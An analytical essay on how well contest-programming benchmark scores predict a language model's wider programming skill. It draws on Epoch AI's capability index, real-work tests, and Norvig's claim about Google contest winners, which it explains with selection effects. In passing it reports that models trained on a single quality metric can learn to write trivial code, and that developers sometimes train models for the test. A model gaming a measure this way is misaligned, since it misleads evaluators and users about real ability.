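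A single score doesn't separate the ability to find a method from the ability to carry it out. GPT-OSS-20B solved twice as many problems as Claude Sonnet 4 when the models were given only the problems. When they were also given the expert's editorials, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 40 and GPT-OSS-20B solved 39. The two models were about equally good at carrying out a given method, and the gap in their ordinary scores came from how well they found one themselves.

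Some of the failures that remain when models have an expert's editorial are probably failures to understand it, though Hadhoud and colleagues treat them as failures of implementation. The experts wrote for readers who know the standard techniques of competitive programming, and they left out steps those readers can fill in. When three open models worked from editorials by stronger models, which tend to be longer and more explicit, some results were better than with the expert's version. So the experiment separates the two skills only roughly, and the models may be better at writing code than the last column suggests.

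Strong models seem to have the most difficulty finding a correct method. A medallist from the International Olympiad in Informatics read 22 editorials that GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 had written for 11 of the problems. Fifteen described a correct method, and 12 of those led to accepted programs. The other seven described methods that were wrong or too slow, and none led to an accepted program, so seven of the ten failures began with the method. Only one editorial seriously misunderstood the problem. The sample is small and comes from one reader and one contest, but it fits the finding in LiveCodeBench Pro that o3-mini's errors were more often in the algorithm than in the code.

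A high contest score therefore shows that a model can both find a method and implement it, at least in a short program. A low score is harder to interpret, because a model may be able to implement methods that it can't find. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 17% of these problems alone but could implement almost half of them once it had the idea, and much ordinary programming uses methods that are already in a library or a textbook.

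### The case that one ability drives many scores

Models that do well on one test usually do well on others, which is the strongest reason to think that these scores carry over to other work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines 39 benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the underlying data, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models.

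One weighted sum of the benchmark scores accounted for about half of the variation among models. All its weights were positive and fairly similar. Aider polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, had a weight of 0.29, close to the 0.30 for a set of graduate-level science questions. SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real bugs in existing projects, had 0.23. So scores on small exercises, bug fixing and science questions tend to rise together. The method may slightly exaggerate this, because the researcher filled in missing scores with those of similar models.

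In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. In the equation above, two tests with equal loadings on a single ability would each need a loading of about 0.85 to have a correlation of 0.73.

Models' scores on different coding tests correlate with each other, which supports convergent validity. But they correlate nearly as well with scores on tests of mathematics and general reasoning, which weakens the case for discriminant validity. A coding score seems to measure mostly a model's overall capability, and to a lesser extent skill specific to programming.

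Benchmarks agree partly because the models compared span a wide range. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark, but that benchmarks may rank models released close together differently. Some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the general index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On the software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164, so choosing by the general index would have given a slightly weaker model for that work.

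Whether improvement at contest problems should help with other tasks depends on why the scores move together. The Epoch AI researcher describes two possible explanations. In the "deep" one, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so any real improvement at contest problems should help elsewhere. In the "contingent" one, models have many separate abilities, which rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Improvement at contest problems would then come with improvement elsewhere only if the developer had also trained the model on other kinds of work. Benchmark scores look much the same in either case, but the researcher found slight evidence for the contingent explanation in a second, weaker component of the scores, which showed Claude models doing well at tasks involving many steps and less well at vision and advanced mathematics.

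The tests have two other strengths. First, their verdicts do not depend on anyone's taste, so two groups that run the same tests on the same program should nearly always agree. Most measures of code quality lack this property. According to Kadam, language models that act as judges tend to prefer longer answers, and models trained to score well on a single automatic quality measure can learn to write trivial code. Second, human results provide an independent measure of difficulty. Hadhoud and colleagues sorted their problems by the share of human teams that had solved them, and the average model solved 41.3% of the easiest third, 22.2% of the middle third and 8.0% of the hardest. What makes a problem hard for people also seems to make it harder for models, which would be surprising if models were only matching surface patterns in the text.

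### Tests on real projects and real jobs

The most direct evidence on whether contest skill carries over would be a correlation between the same models' contest scores and their success on tasks in real repositories. No such correlation seems to have been published. Epoch AI's analyses come closest, but they cover few contest programming tests, and their principal component analysis left out every benchmark created before 2023, including HumanEval and MBPP.

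Models now succeed at a great deal of repository work. Kadam reports that the leading system reached 97.00% on SWE-bench Verified in September 2026. OpenAI had stopped using that benchmark in February because of growing contamination, so the figure is probably too high for new bugs. It is still strong evidence that models can do more than write isolated functions. But the models were trained on both isolated functions and repository work, so the score doesn't settle whether skill at one produces skill at the other.

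Epoch AI also tested models on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye give three reasons why benchmark scores may not reflect how well models do useful work. Test makers often base the difficulty on what earlier models could do rather than on what people can do. They also tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade. Finally, developers sometimes train models for the test.

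*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the October 2026 version of the test covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The tasks required models to gather context and use tools, and Epoch AI graded the results by the standard it applies to its own staff. The top two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%.

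A new round in November tested newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the same year, OpenAI's system beat the best human contestants at the AtCoder finals.

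The result is strong evidence that models with nearly equal benchmark scores can differ a lot in useful work. It is weaker evidence about programming, because a model might do poorly at designing a graphic or planning a research project and still program very well. There are few tasks, and the same organisation set and graded them. The standard is also demanding, since work that meets most of the requirements still fails. However, on one task, the analysis of a data center, two Claude models reached the level Epoch AI expects of a contractor.

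The evidence so far supports only limited conclusions from these scores about programming work in a company. If one model solves 80% of new contest problems and another solves 20%, the first is very probably better at that work too. If they solve 80% and 77%, the scores are almost no help in choosing between them.

### The contest winners at Google

People have also argued about whether contest results measure the ability of human programmers. Peter Norvig, then a director of research at Google, said in a talk that the company had used machine learning to find which employee traits predicted good job performance. He was surprised that winning programming contests predicted worse performance. He suggested that contest winners are used to producing solutions quickly, while the job rewards people who are more reflective and make sure their work is right.

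A negative correlation among Google's employees can arise even if contest skill does no harm, because Google had already selected them. The correlation therefore does not establish this explanation, although the explanation would also fit models trained on thousands of contest problems.

*Berkson's paradox* (2015) illustrates this with a university that gives applicants a contest score and a job score, each from 0 to 100, and admits everyone whose total is at least 150. Suppose the two scores are unrelated and evenly spread. One applicant in eight gets in. Applicants with a contest score of 100 need a job score of at least 50, so those admitted have an average job score of 75. Applicants with a contest score of 60 need at least 90, so those admitted average 95. The correlation between the two scores is zero among all applicants but −0.5 among those admitted.

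Google's case differs in that contest skill and job skill are probably related in the general population, since most people can't program at all. *Norvig's claim that programming competitions correlate negatively with being good* (2015) simulates this with a slight positive correlation. If the company hires exactly the right people, the correlation among those hired stays positive, at almost 0.2. If it gives contests too much weight in hiring, the correlation among those hired becomes negative. The company could correct this by giving contest results less weight, rather than counting them against applicants.

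Furrow (2017), a former engineering lead for Google's Code Jam contest, says in *No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers* that Google did give contest results too much weight in hiring in the early 2000s. He got an internship there after one phone interview, with a physics degree, no experience and a good Code Jam result. He adds that the study gave the same label to the winner of a major contest and to someone who had lost a regional one, so it could not measure the effect of contest skill. Furrow was defending a contest he had helped run, and he describes part of his account as hearsay, but the point about selection does not depend on it.

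Selection may also explain another of Norvig's observations, quoted in *Interviewing* (2010). One of the best predictors of success at Google was having received the worst possible score from one interviewer. Someone hired despite such a score must have strongly impressed the other interviewers.

Norvig later withdrew the finding about contests, saying that the correlation had appeared in a small early data set and went away when Google collected more data. So there is no good evidence that contest success makes people worse at their jobs, and little evidence of how well it predicts good performance. *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* (2015) notes a broader debate over whether tests of programming proficiency predict performance at work, and it cites a study in which many beginners passed tests while misunderstanding what some of the statements in their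 programs did.

Selection can also affect comparisons between models. Companies tend to release a model when it is good enough overall, and people mostly compare the leading ones. Among those, the models that are best at contests may well be slightly worse at another skill, as in the applicants example, even though the two skills are positively correlated across all models.

A high contest score is weaker evidence of other programming skills in a model than in a person. A person usually gets very good at contests through years of practice, and along the way learns to debug, to read other people's code and to judge when a method will be too slow. A model's score can rise without any of that. Ficek and colleagues roughly quadrupled Nemotron-3-Nano's score on LiveCodeBench Pro by training it on worked contest solutions, but the model did not necessarily become much better at jobs like repairing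 the shop's accounts program.

Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, connect such cases with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Drawing on 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety, they conclude that benchmark scores remain useful evidence but need interpretation. To interpret scores on small programming problems, it helps most to know how the model was trained. A high contest score is fair evidence of general programming skill if developers trained the model broadly, but only of skill at contest problems if they trained it mainly on those.
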